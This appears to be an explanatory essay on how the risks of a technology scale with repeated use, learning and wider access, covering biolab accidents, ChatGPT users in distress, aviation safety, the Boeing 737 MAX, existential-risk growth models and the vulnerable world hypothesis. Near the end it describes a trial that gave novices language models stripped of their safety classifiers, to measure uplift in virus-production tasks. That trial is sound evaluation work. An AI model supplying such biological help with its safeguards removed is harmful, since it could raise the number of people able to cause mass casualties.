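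Laboratories may be the wrong thing to count. While registered laboratories more than tripled, the institutions that ran them increased by 61 percent, from 150 to 242, and the people approved for access by only 24 percent, from 8,335 to 10,365. If human error causes most accidents, the best value for n is probably hours of hands-on work, and the number of people is a closer substitute for that than the number of laboratories. The tripling is therefore poor evidence that risk tripled. There were, however, reasons to fear that p was rising. Many of the workers were new, no national standard governed their training, and the programme's budget fell from $14.2 million to $12.1 million while its inspectors increased only from 25 to 28.

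GAO recommended that a single body assess the combined risk. White House staff disagreed in 2012, and GAO closed the recommendation as not implemented. CIDRAP's *GAO report reiterates biolab oversight gaps* reports that in 2013 the White House science office denied that expansion had increased the overall risk. GAO answered that an extra laboratory adds its own risk to the national total, even though it does not make the others more dangerous. GAO's reasoning is correct if new laboratories do additional work at the old failure rate. The science office could still have been right if the rate had fallen far enough, or if the new laboratories had taken over work from less safe ones. Settling the disagreement would have required the assessment that GAO had recommended.

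Worldwide numbers are even less certain. Cohen and colleagues report 51 level 4 laboratories in operation in 2023, with 18 more planned or under construction, whereas Merler and colleagues had cited 38 from data collected in 2010 and 2011. *Biorisk Management in High-Containment Laboratories* (Garbuglia, Zulian and colleagues, 2026) gives other level 4 totals ranging from 43 to 110, and a total of 3,515 for level 3. Koblentz (2024) testified to a US Senate committee that the growing number of maximum-containment laboratories was increasing the risk of accidents. The formula also shows the risk rising if p has not fallen, but the size of the increase can't be calculated without reliable values for p and n.

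Records of past accidents cannot supply p. Garbuglia and colleagues cite a study that found 309 incidents between 2000 and 2021, including eight fatal ones, and traced 69.3 percent of the incidents to procedural errors by staff. Dividing that total, about 14 a year, by the number of laboratories would give a meaningless rate, because many countries do not require reports and nobody has a complete list of laboratories. Searches can also miss many events. For *High-risk human-caused pathogen exposure events from 1975-2016*, Manheim and Lewis (2022) collected 71 events, some deliberate, from news stories, official documents and journals. An earlier review of the medical literature had found only three of them. Workers who fear blame and laboratories that fear losing funds also have reasons not to report accidents.

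Klotz's rate also leaves out accidents like the anthrax shipments, in which staff send out live microbes they believe are dead. GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2016) gives no total for such failures between 2003 and 2015 because the number was unknown.

### How testing staff changes the rate

Safety measures such as routine staff testing can reduce the chance that a laboratory infection becomes an outbreak. High-containment laboratories do not normally test workers who have no symptoms. Cohen and colleagues simulated the effect of routine testing in a population of 20 laboratory workers and 980 other people. People had about eight close contacts on average, though a few had many more. One randomly chosen worker caught a virus similar to the original strain of the Covid-19 virus. The researchers simulated its spread for 100 days and counted 50 or more infections as an outbreak.

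The simulations covered 192 combinations of how often staff took a test, what share of infections the test could detect, and how long an infected person waited before isolation. Each combination was run 1,000 times. Without routine testing, the chance of an outbreak was 0.42. One test a week reduced it to 0.30 if the test caught at most half of infections and isolation took two days, or to 0.20 if the test caught up to 80 percent and isolation took one day. Under the better assumptions, five tests a week reduced it to 0.12.

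These are chances after a worker has already caught the virus, so testing doesn't change how often accidents happen. But it lowers the p that matters to people outside, the yearly chance that a laboratory starts an outbreak. As an illustration, if Klotz's infection rate applied to this virus, 14 laboratories would have a 7 percent chance of starting at least one outbreak in five years without testing, and a 3.4 to 5 percent chance with weekly tests. Under the more favorable assumptions, 29 laboratories with weekly tests would be about as risky as 14 without them. With more laboratories than that, the risk would exceed its old level despite the tests.

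Repeated testing also produces false alarms. Cohen and colleagues assumed that tests never give a false positive, but acknowledge that false alarms could decide whether a real programme is workable. Suppose a test wrongly flags one healthy person in 1,000. A laboratory that tests 20 workers every week runs 1,040 tests a year, so it would have about one false alarm a year. At Klotz's rate, it would have a real undetected infection about once every 400 years. Staff might reasonably stop taking positive results seriously, so the laboratory would need a second test to confirm each positive result.

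### Chat services with hundreds of millions of users

With hundreds of millions of users, the expected number of failures is more informative than the chance of at least one, provided that p is the probability of a failure. In October 2025 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said that ChatGPT had 800 million weekly users. A failure that affected one user in 100 million each week would happen about eight times a week, and only about one week in 3,000 would pass without it.

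*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (OpenAI, 2025) estimated that about 0.07 percent of users active in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15 percent had conversations with explicit indicators of possible suicidal planning or intent. These percentages measure signs of distress among users, not failures by ChatGPT. Among 800 million users, they come to 560,000 and 1.2 million people. At the same rates, the numbers among a billion users would be 700,000 and 1.5 million.

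The estimates include everyone who showed these signs while using the service, whatever the cause. In the US government's 2023 survey on drug use and health, about 1.4 percent of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year. A service that reaches about a tenth of humanity will have many suicidal users even if it harms none of them. Multiplying the weekly figure by 52 would overstate the yearly total, because some people are counted in more than one week.

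Rare conditions are also hard to count. If automated detection wrongly flagged one user in 1,000, it would produce about 800,000 false cases a week, more than the estimate for psychosis and mania. OpenAI warned that small differences in measurement could change its figures considerably.

The percentages measure exposure, meaning how many vulnerable people the service reaches and could either harm or help. The harm it causes is a different quantity:

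harm caused = people exposed × (chance of a bad outcome with the service − chance without it)

If using ChatGPT raised the chance of a suicide attempt by one in 10,000 among those 1.2 million people, it would cause 120 additional attempts. Lowering the chance by the same amount would prevent 120, and OpenAI's percentages are equally consistent with either effect. Estimating the effect would require comparing similar people who did and did not use the service, or who used versions that responded differently.

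OpenAI compared the versions only on the quality of their replies. It used automated grading on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about self-harm and suicide, and 91 percent of replies from an updated GPT-5 met its standards, against 77 percent from the previous version. The share of poor replies fell from 23 to 9 percent. Applying the 9 percent to all 1.2 million people would be wrong, because OpenAI had chosen unusually hard cases, and a poor reply does not always change what someone does next.

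## Learning: when wider use makes a technology safer

In the repetition formula, the chance of failure per use is fixed, but for many technologies it falls as people use them more, because they find and repair faults that the designers missed.

### Wildavsky's case for trial and error

The political scientist Aaron Wildavsky, in *Searching for Safety* (1988), gave the best-known argument that wider use can make a technology safer. He compared two strategies. Under anticipation, regulators try to identify a danger in advance and prevent it, usually by slowing or forbidding trials of the new technology. Under resilience, people try things, notice what goes wrong, recover, and fix the problem. Wildavsky thought resilience was usually better, though he agreed that society should sometimes try to prevent large-scale harm.

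His first reason was that anticipation requires knowledge that people rarely have. Wildavsky and Wildavsky write in *Risk and Safety* that regulators must know what the harm will be, how likely it is, and how to prevent it without making things worse. Much of that knowledge about a new technology comes only from using it. Wildavsky called the demand for proof of safety before use "trial without error". A regulator who forbids the trial avoids the error but loses whatever people would have learned from the trial.

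Prohibition can also cause harm. Contemporary Thinkers summarises Wildavsky's argument that if a government bans a slightly toxic chemical with a long record of use, manufacturers may replace it with a less well-understood one. He therefore wanted regulators to compare benefits with harms, including the benefits people lose when a useful product never reaches them. Finally, he argued that trial and error makes societies richer and more knowledgeable, which helps them deal with dangers that nobody predicted.

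In *Hazards, Risks, and Enterprise*, a review of the book, Short (1990) explains that Wildavsky preferred anticipation when people can predict a danger well and know what to do about it. Trial and error also works only while the errors are small enough to survive. Wildavsky and Weiner (1978) wrote in *The Prophylactic Presidency* that if the slightest error could spread through a system and cause a catastrophe, people would need to anticipate the difficulties from which they could not recover.

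Short accepted much of this but thought Wildavsky went too far in inferring that, because society keeps getting safer despite constant new hazards, the safety benefits of new technology must outweigh its dangers. Governments also made people safer by monitoring public health and acting early, so anticipation deserves some of the credit. Short also objected that Wildavsky added up benefits and harms across society and paid little attention to how they were distributed. This matters because the people injured in an early trial are often not the ones who benefit from the lesson.

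### How fast the failure rate must fall

Wildavsky gives reasons to expect learning, but total harm depends on how fast people learn. Let N be the number of uses a year, as a multiple of the starting number, and let b measure the speed of learning:

failure rate = starting rate × N^(−b)

failures per year = starting failures × N^(1−b)

Suppose the failure rate falls by 20 percent each time use doubles, so that 2^(−b) = 0.8 and b is about 0.32. The aircraft engineer Theodore Wright found a similar pattern in 1936 for the labour needed to build an aeroplane. If a million uses a year cause 100 failures at the start, a billion uses a year will cause about 10,800, which is 108 times as many, even though each use is about nine times less likely to fail.

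| Fall in failure rate with each doubling of use | b | Failures after a thousandfold spread, as a multiple of the starting number |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 1,000 |
| 20 percent | 0.32 | 108 |
| 30 percent | 0.51 | 29 |
| 50 percent | 1 | 1 |
| 60 percent | 1.32 | 0.11 |

Total failures stay level only if the failure rate halves each time use doubles, and most steady improvement would fall short of that. The model also makes the optimistic assumptions that learning never reaches a limit and that all failures are equally bad, so it cannot describe worst-case harm.

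### Commercial aviation

Airlines have beaten that standard for half a century. Arnold Barnett and Jan Reig Torra of MIT calculated the risk that a passenger boarding a commercial flight will die on it, from an accident or a deliberate attack. MIT News' *Study: Flying keeps getting safer* lists their results by decade, and IndexMundi's *World - Air transport* gives the World Bank's yearly passenger numbers. Multiplying the average yearly number of passengers by the risk gives a rough number of deaths per year.

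| Period | Risk of death per boarding | Average passengers a year | Implied deaths a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1977 | 1 in 350,000 | 0.41 billion | 1,180 |
| 1978–1987 | 1 in 750,000 | 0.71 billion | 950 |
| 1988–1997 | 1 in 1.3 million | 1.18 billion | 900 |
| 1998–2007 | 1 in 2.7 million | 1.78 billion | 660 |
| 2008–2017 | 1 in 7.9 million | 3.02 billion | 380 |

Between the first decade and the last, traffic grew about sevenfold and the risk per boarding fell by a factor of about 23, so deaths fell by roughly two-thirds. In the model, b is about 1.6. Deaths came closest to rising between the second and third decades, when traffic grew by 65 percent and deaths fell by only about 5 percent. In 2018–2022 the risk per boarding fell again, to 1 in 13.7 million. The passenger average for the first decade is slightly too high, because the World Bank series starts in 1970 and lacks 1972.

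These figures show that total harm need not grow with use, but they don't establish that wider use caused the improvement. The risk per boarding has roughly halved every decade, and better engines, radar and computers might have brought much of that decline even if traffic had not grown. Traffic and technology advanced together, so their effects cannot be separated in the worldwide data.

Comparing countries gives a better idea of what institutions contribute. Barnett and Reig Torra sorted countries into three groups by safety record. In the safest group, which includes the United States, the European Union and China, the risk of death per boarding in 2018–2022 was about 1 in 80 million. In the least safe group, where airlines can buy the same models of aircraft, it was 36.5 times as high, or about 1 in 2.2 million. American airlines had the same risk in 1994–96, according to Barnett's slides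 (NEXTOR, 2019). In the late 1990s the Federal Aviation Administration, which regulates American aviation, set a goal of cutting the fatality rate by 80 percent by 2007. By 2007–2015 the risk per boarding had fallen by 98 percent.

Barnett credits better technology, extensive training, and the work of bodies such as the FAA and the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates crashes. The NTSB is independent of the FAA and the industry and publishes its findings in full. Regulators can then require a repair on every aircraft of the same type, so one airline's crash can make all the others safer. After an airliner and a small private plane collided over Cerritos, California, in 1986, for example, Congress required airliners to carry equipment that warns pilots of nearby aircraft. The industry also learns from near misses, because pilots can report them anonymously and without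 blame.

### What people need in order to learn from failures

Aviation had several advantages that other technologies may lack. Crashes in the 1970s were frequent enough to show patterns. Nobody could hide them, and flight recorders usually helped investigators find the cause. No crash was large enough to end aviation or destroy the society that depended on it. Airlines and manufacturers also had a strong reason to prevent crashes, because frightened passengers stop buying tickets.

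Each condition can fail. A fault that causes one disaster a century gives engineers almost nothing to study. A laboratory infection may go unnoticed or unreported. If a drug slightly raises the rate of a common disease, no single patient's illness can be traced to it. People would learn from a pandemic started by an escaped virus, but only after enormous harm.

Sometimes people have the evidence and fail to act. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. The NTSB then found that helicopters and commercial planes had already come close to each other near the airport more than 15,000 times in just over three years.

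### The Boeing 737 MAX

A Boeing 737 MAX crashed in Indonesia in October 2018, and another crashed in Ethiopia in March 2019. The two crashes killed 346 people, almost as many as air crashes killed worldwide in an average year of the previous decade. In both cases a sensor gave false readings to a program called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the aircraft's nose down until the pilots lost control.

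Barkett, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *The Normalization of Deviance in AI Development*, trace the fault to competition with Airbus. Boeing fitted larger engines to an old design because this was faster and cheaper than designing a new aircraft and let airlines avoid costly simulator training for their pilots. The engines changed how the aircraft handled, and Boeing added MCAS to compensate. Boeing first intended MCAS to act only in rare situations. It later gave MCAS more power over the aircraft and let it rely on a single sensor, and at each step someone judged the change acceptable.

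Boeing also misused past experience. In *Unsafe at any AUC*, Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026) report that the company cited the program's good record on a military tanker, the KC-46, as sufficient evidence that it was safe. But the tanker's version compared two sensors, and its pilots could override it more easily. The tanker's safe flights were therefore weak evidence of what would happen when the MAX's only active sensor failed. In the learning model, past uses count towards N only if the part that might fail has stayed the same.

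The day before the first Boeing 737 MAX crash, a different crew had the same fault on the same aircraft and landed, but their report left out details that could have warned the next crew. After the crash, the FAA estimated that the MAX might have as many as 15 more fatal crashes over the life of the fleet if nobody fixed the problem. It warned pilots but let the MAX keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and the second crash came less than five months after the first.

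The FAA had also become less independent. Boeing employees did much of the safety analysis for it, and FAA managers overruled FAA engineers who raised concerns. Decades of safe flying had made this arrangement seem reasonable. But in Barnett and Reig Torra's figures, the deaths count against the least safe group of countries, which includes Indonesia and Ethiopia. Comparing airlines by country can therefore miss a fault that began with an American manufacturer and its regulator.

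This is only partly a case of good-faith deployment. Many of the people involved believed the aircraft was safe, but Boeing admitted in 2021 that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS. Prosecutors brought only one of the pilots to trial, and a jury later acquitted him.

### Normalisation of deviance

The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the term "normalisation of deviance" in her study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart in 1986, killing its seven astronauts. The term describes how people gradually accept a breach of their own safety standards because nothing terrible has happened yet. On earlier flights, engineers had seen hot gas erode the rubber seals in the shuttle's booster rockets. Each time the shuttle came back safely, the damage seemed more acceptable. By the night before the launch, engineers who feared that cold weather would make the seals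 fail had to prove that the flight was unsafe, when managers should have had to prove that it was safe.

*Challenger* was on the shuttle programme's 25th flight. A vehicle with a one-in-ten chance of failing on each flight would still complete 24 flights in a row about 8 percent of the time, so the earlier successes were weak evidence that the risk was low. The eroded seals were much stronger evidence that it was high.

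Barkett and colleagues name four causes of normalisation. Pressure to deliver makes safety work look like an obstacle. Past success makes people overconfident. Information gets lost between departments, so decision-makers may never hear what the engineers know. Regulators grow close to the companies they oversee. Normalisation is a particular danger in good-faith deployment because none of these causes requires anyone to intend harm.

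Barkett and colleagues argue that all four causes are present at the leading AI companies. These companies compete to release new models, treat good test results and uneventful releases as evidence of safety, and largely write and enforce their own safety rules. Several safety researchers have left and said publicly that their employers put products ahead of safety. The argument about past success is the most convincing, because developers keep changing their models and, as with MCAS, the safe use of one version is limited evidence that a more capable one is safe. Barkett and colleagues therefore want developers to provide new evidence of safety for each generation.

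The paper's three historical cases all ended in disaster, so they cannot establish how often normalising deviance leads to one. The paper acknowledges this, and also that the evidence from AI companies fits a more favourable explanation, in which the companies are learning and adapting under difficult conditions. It proposes distinguishing the two by checking what prompts companies to change their safety policies, which nobody has yet done. Changing them in response to new information about risk would suggest learning, while loosening them when competitors gain ground would suggest normalisation of deviance.

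### Faster growth and catastrophic risk

Wildavsky believed that growth makes people safer even though it creates new dangers. The economists Leopold Aschenbrenner and Philip Trammell have modeled that idea mathematically for existential catastrophes, such as human extinction. Their model is about how fast technology advances, not how many people use it.

Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024), in *Existential Risk and Growth*, give two reasons why faster progress could help. The first is that humanity would spend less time at each dangerous stage. Suppose people need another century of progress at today's pace to develop technologies that end the danger, and that the average risk until then is 0.2 percent a year. Adding up the yearly risks gives H = 100 × 0.002 = 0.2, and the chance of a catastrophe is

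1 − e^(−H) = 18 percent

If progress were twice as fast, the yearly risk would rise sooner, but the dangerous period would last 50 years and the chance would fall to 9.5 percent.

The second reason is that richer people will pay more for safety. A little more consumption matters less to someone who already has plenty, while staying alive matters at least as much. Growiec and Prettner (2025), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, give the formula in one version of the model as

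yearly risk = constant × C^ε × x^β

where C is consumption and x is the share of output that people consume. They spend the rest on reducing risk. Growth raises C and so raises the risk at first, but a richer society chooses a smaller x. If x falls fast enough, the risk rises and then declines, a pattern that economists call a Kuznets curve. Faster growth brings the decline forward.

The argument depends heavily on where the risk comes from. Living with existing technology, such as nuclear weapons, creates "state risk", which accumulates for as long as people remain at that stage of technology. Developing new technology creates "transition risk", for example from a dangerous first experiment. Doing the same experiments sooner does not by itself change the total transition risk. But faster growth increases it if doing experiments faster makes them disproportionately more dangerous, according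 to a passage of the paper quoted in 2PM's *Strategy* (2026).

A simple illustration shows how the two risks can pull in opposite directions. Let g be the speed of progress, with today's speed equal to 1, and suppose that

H = 0.16 ÷ g + 0.04 × g

The first term is state risk and the second is transition risk. With the invented numbers used here, H is 0.20 at today's speed. It falls to 0.16 if the speed doubles, but returns to 0.20 at four times today's speed. At either eight times or half today's speed, H is 0.34. Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) conclude that the safest rate of growth is typically positive and could easily be high. How high depends on the sizes of the two risks.

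The argument also needs progress in safety to keep up with progress in dangerous technology. In the original version of *Existential Risk and Growth*, Aschenbrenner warned that a catastrophe may be unavoidable if risk grows quickly with the size of the economy and research soon brings diminishing returns. The model's hopeful results also require reasonably good policy. In the 2019 forum discussion *Existential Risk and Economic Growth*, a commenter objected that rich countries may still build dangerous weapons because they fear being conquered. Growiec and Prettner add that the formula applies to an economy that humans still control, which advanced AI might change.

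Developers can also do safety research first instead of speeding up everything. Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, models an AI company that spends all its computing power on safety research before it develops more capable AI. The company's computing power doubles every six months, so if it starts development a year late, it can follow its original development path with one-eighth of its computers instead of half, and use some of the others for more safety research. In one scenario, such a plan reduces the chance of catastrophe from 75 percent to 8 percent. The delay adds months of state risk, but the safety research makes every later month less dangerous.

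Those percentages depend on the judgements of a forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, and on an assumption about how much a month of research improves safety, which Gan stresses nobody has measured. If safety research achieves little, a pause mostly prolongs the danger from existing models, but if it achieves a lot, even a short pause could prevent more harm than faster growth would.

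## Access: what changes when more people can use a technology

Access here means the number of people able to use a technology, whether or not they do. People learn from failures most readily when they want the technology to work and can see what went wrong. As access widens, some of the people who gain it will want to do harm, some will be careless, and some will mean well but misjudge the consequences.

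When new users are less careful than existing ones, wider access can raise harm per use as well as total harm. Suppose 1,000 trained technicians use a machine, and each has a 1 in 10,000 chance of causing a serious accident in a year. Together they cause about one accident a decade. The manufacturer then sells a cheaper version to 9,000 people with little training, each with a 1 in 1,000 yearly chance of causing such an accident. These newcomers cause about nine accidents a year. There are now ten times as many users and 91 times as many accidents, although no one has become more careless. But newcomers are not always worse. The first buyers of antilock brakes were risk-takers, which suggests that early users can be more dangerous than later ones.

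Writers worry most about access to synthetic biology. Microbes reproduce, so one person's mistake or attack, or an infection that escapes from a laboratory, could in principle harm people everywhere.

### Well-meaning users who misjudge

A gene drive is a genetic change that nearly all of an organism's offspring inherit, instead of the usual half, so it can spread through a wild population. Scientists might use one to stop mosquitoes carrying malaria, but they disagree about the risks. Suppose that five research groups could each release such a mosquito, and that the release would in fact do more harm than good. Each group studies the question independently and has a 10 percent chance of wrongly judging the release beneficial. The chance that at least one group goes ahead is

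1 − (1 − 0.1)^5 = 41 percent

If 20 groups each have an independent 10 percent chance of misjudging a harmful action as beneficial, the chance that at least one does so is 88 percent. *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity* (Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg, 2016) calls this problem the "unilateralist's curse". The formula is the same as for repeated trials, but the failure here is an error of judgement, which can happen even if no group is selfish, careless or biased. The most optimistic group decides for everyone, and the more groups there are, the more its estimate is likely to exceed the truth.

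In the model of the unilateralist's curse, each group's estimate of an act's value equals the true value plus a random error, and a group acts if its estimate is positive. If the true value is −1 and the errors have a standard deviation of 1, a single group has a 16 percent chance of acting. With four groups, the chance that at least one acts is about 50 percent. This chance falls quickly as the act gets more harmful, and at a true value of −3 it is less than 1 percent even with five groups. The curse therefore leads mostly to moderately harmful acts, unless the groups' errors are about as large as the harm.

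Australia's rabbits are one of the paper's real cases. Many landowners could have introduced wild rabbits to Australia, but few of the animals lived there until 1859, when the grazier Thomas Austin imported a dozen or two from England for hunting. Their descendants destroyed large areas of farmland.

Groups can reduce the problem by deciding together. If the five groups in the example follow a majority vote, a harmful release needs at least three mistaken groups, which has a 0.9 percent chance of happening. Requiring unanimity would be a poor substitute, because if each group has a 10 percent chance of wrongly rejecting a beneficial release, the chance that at least one blocks it is again 41 percent. Bostrom and colleagues call this the same curse in reverse, and give vetoes in the UN Security Council as an example.

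Groups that cannot communicate can still be more cautious. Each can ask what it should believe if it were the only one that wanted to proceed, since the others' reluctance would be evidence against the act. In one version of the model, two groups should each act only if their estimate of the act's value exceeds 0.54, and four groups only if it exceeds 1. American microbiologists conferred instead. In 1974 they agreed to pause research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, until they could discuss its safety. They agreed on guidelines at the Asilomar conference in February 1975.

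The world has probably also benefited from some people who acted against their colleagues' judgment. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which showed how badly the Vietnam War was going, although most colleagues with the same access presumably thought it wrong to leak them. Bostrom and colleagues admit that deferring to the majority might not have made history go better on the whole, and an online reply, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, builds on that admission. But Bostrom and colleagues suggest that people may remember the mavericks who succeeded and forget the ones who did damage. They also think past societies may have been so deferential to authority that extra boldness helped, which may no longer be true of science.

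Neither side has counted unilateral acts and their results. The argument is strongest for acts that nobody can undo, such as releasing an organism that spreads. It is weaker where groups rely on the same evidence. If all five read the same flawed study, they will tend to be wrong together. The chance of a release then stays closer to 10 percent, but a vote will not prevent it.

### Sotos's model

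The physician John Sotos (2017), in *Biotechnology and the lifetime of technical civilizations*, modelled what happens as more people become able to cause a catastrophe. He wanted to know why astronomers have found no signs of other civilisations, and suggested that biotechnology may destroy them. His model has two quantities. E is the number of people, groups or states able to end civilisation, and P is the chance that any one of them does so in a given year. If they act independently and E and P stay constant, then

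chance of surviving y years = (1 − P)^(E × y)

median time to catastrophe ≈ 0.7 ÷ (E × P)

average time to catastrophe ≈ 1 ÷ (E × P)

In a model where each person able to cause a catastrophe has a probability P of triggering one, doubling the number of such people halves the expected time until a catastrophe happens. P covers every reason for triggering one, including ineptitude and poor safety design as well as hatred, so the model also applies to careless users.

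To estimate how large E could become, Sotos searched PubMed, a database of medical research, for papers on genetic techniques. Between 2008 and 2015, about 1.56 million people published at least one such paper, and about 180,000 published five or more. The table shows the median time to catastrophe for several values of E and P.

| People able to cause a catastrophe (E) | Median if P is 1 in 10 million a year | Median if P is 1 in 1 billion a year |
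|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 700 years | 70,000 years |
| 180,000 | 39 years | 3,900 years |
| 1 million | 7 years | 700 years |

The risk of a catastrophe in the near future can be serious even when the median time to one is long. With a median of 700 years, the chance of a catastrophe within ten years is about 1 percent. If E rises by 1 percent a year, a median of 600 years falls to about 190.

The arithmetic is sound, but the inputs are very uncertain. Sotos uses the authors listed in PubMed to estimate how many people might be able to exploit some future discovery. They could not end civilisation with what they know today, and he does not claim that they could. E counts only people who could both make and deliver the weapon, so he puts it at about two for nuclear weapons, the leaders of the United States and Russia, even though the basic designs are widely known. No one has measured P, and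 changing it by a factor of 100 changes the answer by the same factor.

P may also change as access widens. Today's biologists trained for years among colleagues who could notice disturbing behaviour. If a technique becomes easy enough to learn in a few months, some people may learn it to use it as a weapon. Even a few such people would raise the average P, and the time to catastrophe would fall faster than it would from growth in E alone.

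### The vulnerable world hypothesis

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. Most have been white, meaning beneficial, and some have been grey. A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He hypothesises that if technological development continues, people will at some point gain capabilities that make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves what he calls the "semi-anarchic default condition".

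That condition has three features. States can't reliably stop individuals and small groups from breaking the law. No institution can reliably solve global problems that require states to cooperate. People's motives vary so widely that a few, whom Bostrom calls the "apocalyptic residual", would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves. By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a fall of more than half in global economic output that lasts over a decade.

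Of the cases in Nick Bostrom's "The Vulnerable World Hypothesis", "easy nukes" depends most on access. Bostrom imagines that anyone could have made a nuclear bomb from glass, metal and a battery. The physicists who discovered this could not have kept it secret for long, and governments could not have removed every piece of glass and metal. Among billions of people, hundreds would probably have destroyed a city, out of hatred, delusion, greed or curiosity.

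A technology that does more damage per use can threaten civilisation even if it is harder to use. Suppose a team of five semi-skilled people would need a year to build one small nuclear bomb. Bostrom thinks most cities would probably survive. If the same team could instead make a disease that would kill billions from a single release, he expects civilisation would be destroyed within a few years. This is why biology worries him more than explosives.

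"The Vulnerable World Hypothesis" includes routes to devastation that don't require malice. Many ordinary users might each do slight damage that adds up to a disaster, as in a more severe version of global warming, or well-intentioned scientists might run an experiment with a hidden catastrophic risk. Denying access to people with destructive motives would not help in either case.

Bostrom claims only that nobody has good grounds for confidence that the hypothesis is false. History cannot refute it, because a technology that by default destroys the civilization that invents it could still be discovered. In *Vulnerable world hypothesis*, the economist Robin Hanson (2018) doubted that technology is making mass destruction easier for small groups in the way that "easy nukes" suggests. Whether it is doing so depends on how many people want to cause mass harm, how much skill they need, and how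 well others can defend themselves.

### How rare is the intent to cause mass harm?

A few people have wanted to kill on a large scale. Bostrom cites al-Qaeda and the Japanese sect Aum Shinrikyo, both of which sought nuclear and biological weapons. Aum killed 13 people with nerve gas on the Tokyo subway in 1995, but its earlier attempts to use biological agents caused no known deaths. The FBI concluded that the American anthrax letters of 2001 came from a scientist at an army biodefence laboratory, so training and official approval do not exclude everyone with bad intentions. None of these attacks came close to threatening civilisation, and it is unclear how many people would attempt something on that scale.

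James Diggans is responsible for biosecurity at Twist Bioscience, a company that makes DNA to order. In Science News' *AI-designed proteins test biosecurity safeguards* (2025), he says that "close to zero" people have tried to produce malicious proteins. Twist is well placed to notice such attempts, but it cannot count people who were deterred by its checks or whose orders looked innocent.

Even a perfect record would leave P uncertain. If 180,000 people had been able to cause a catastrophe for the past 20 years and none had, that would be 3.6 million person-years without one. A standard statistical rule puts the upper 95 percent limit on P at 3 divided by that number, or about 1 in 1.2 million per person per year. At that rate, the median time to catastrophe in Sotos's model would be less than five years. The same record would fit a rate of 1 in a billion, with a median of 3,900 years. Long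 experience with few attackers is reassuring about ordinary crime, but it cannot establish that the risk of a much rarer event is acceptably low.

Expert opinion does not settle the matter either. Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) surveyed 272 AI experts in late 2025 for *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*. On average, the experts put the chance that people would cause a catastrophe with AI-enabled weapons or cyberattacks within five years at more than 10 percent, even if governments and companies took practical precautions. But a financial loss of more than $100 billion counted as a catastrophe in the survey, and that is far below Bostrom's threshold. The researchers also stress that the percentages summarise beliefs and are not calibrated frequencies.

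P can change. Milan Ćirković, an astronomer who responded to Bostrom, proposes using deradicalisation to reduce the number of people with apocalyptic motives. He also suggests mapping possible technologies in advance to find the dangerous ones.

### Whether novices can do the work

Instructions give someone a dangerous ability only if they can carry them out. Much laboratory skill is tacit, meaning people learn it through practice and demonstration and find it hard to put into words. If tacit skill is the main obstacle, a chatbot that explains biology well will not give many more people a dangerous ability.

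Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this with 153 people from the Boston area. Most were undergraduates, and none had more than two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They worked alone in an equipped laboratory for eight weeks in the summer of 2025, with training only in safety and the use of AI. Half of them, chosen at random, could search the internet but not use AI. The others could also use the leading language models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the classifiers that normally help block dangerous requests.

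The main measure was how many people completed a core sequence of three tasks that model part of the process of making a virus from its genetic code. They had to grow human cells, assemble DNA, and produce a virus of a type that doctors use in gene therapy. Four of the 77 people with AI (5.2 percent) completed all three, compared with 5 of the 76 without it (6.6 percent).

This result is very imprecise because there were so few successes. The 95 percent interval for the ratio of the groups' success rates runs from 0.24 to 2.62, so the AI might have cut the success rate by about three-quarters or more than doubled it. The researchers had planned for success rates of about 19 percent without AI and 40 percent with it. At the rates they saw, the trial had only a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

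Other measures suggest a modest benefit. In the cell-growing task, 69 percent of people with AI succeeded, against 55 percent without, a difference that just missed statistical significance. For 21 of the 22 stages that the researchers tracked, more people reached the stage with AI than without. An analysis that combined all the tasks estimated that AI multiplies the chance of success in a typical task by 1.4, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Hong and colleagues chose this analysis after the trial, so it deserves less weight than a planned one.

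The participants' difficulties support the idea that skill matters. The models often gave wrong DNA sequences and recommended the wrong materials, and novices may not have known enough to notice. People who used the AI more did no better at growing cells. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, perhaps because a video can show what healthy cells look like. But more than half of the people without AI managed to grow cells, which the researchers had expected to be hard without a teacher. Tacit skill seems to be a much bigger obstacle in some tasks than in others.

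If AI multiplied the number of capable people by 1.4, the median time to catastrophe in Sotos's model would fall by about 30 percent. A factor of 2.6 would cut it by about 60 percent. Both changes are small compared with the uncertainty in P. However, the trial did not measure how many people could carry out an attack. The laboratory supplied the equipment and materials, and the tasks were separate and partly simplified, so a novice working alone would face more obstacles. But a determined group could spend more than eight weeks on the work, and trained biologists may gain more from AI because they can recognise its mistakes.

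The models tested are also more than a year old. Hong and colleagues warn that their results may not be a suitable worst-case estimate, because both the models and people's skill in using them keep improving. The trial is good evidence that mid-2025 models did not turn most novices into competent virologists, but weak evidence about newer models.

### Whether defence spreads too

When a technology spreads, defenders can use it too. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (Garfinkel and Dafoe, 2019) examines who benefits when attackers and defenders both invest more. In its simple models of ground invasions and cyberattacks, growing investment favours the attacker at first and the defender later.

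An invented example shows how this can happen with software. Suppose a program contains 100 flaws. An attacker and a defender search independently, and each finds the same share f of them. The defender repairs every flaw it finds. The average number that the attacker knows about and the defender has not repaired is

100 × f × (1 − f)

| Share of flaws that each side finds | Flaws the attacker can use |
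|---|---|
| 1 percent | 1 |
| 10 percent | 9 |
| 50 percent | 25 |
| 90 percent | 9 |
| 99 percent | 1 |
| 99.9 percent | 0.1 |

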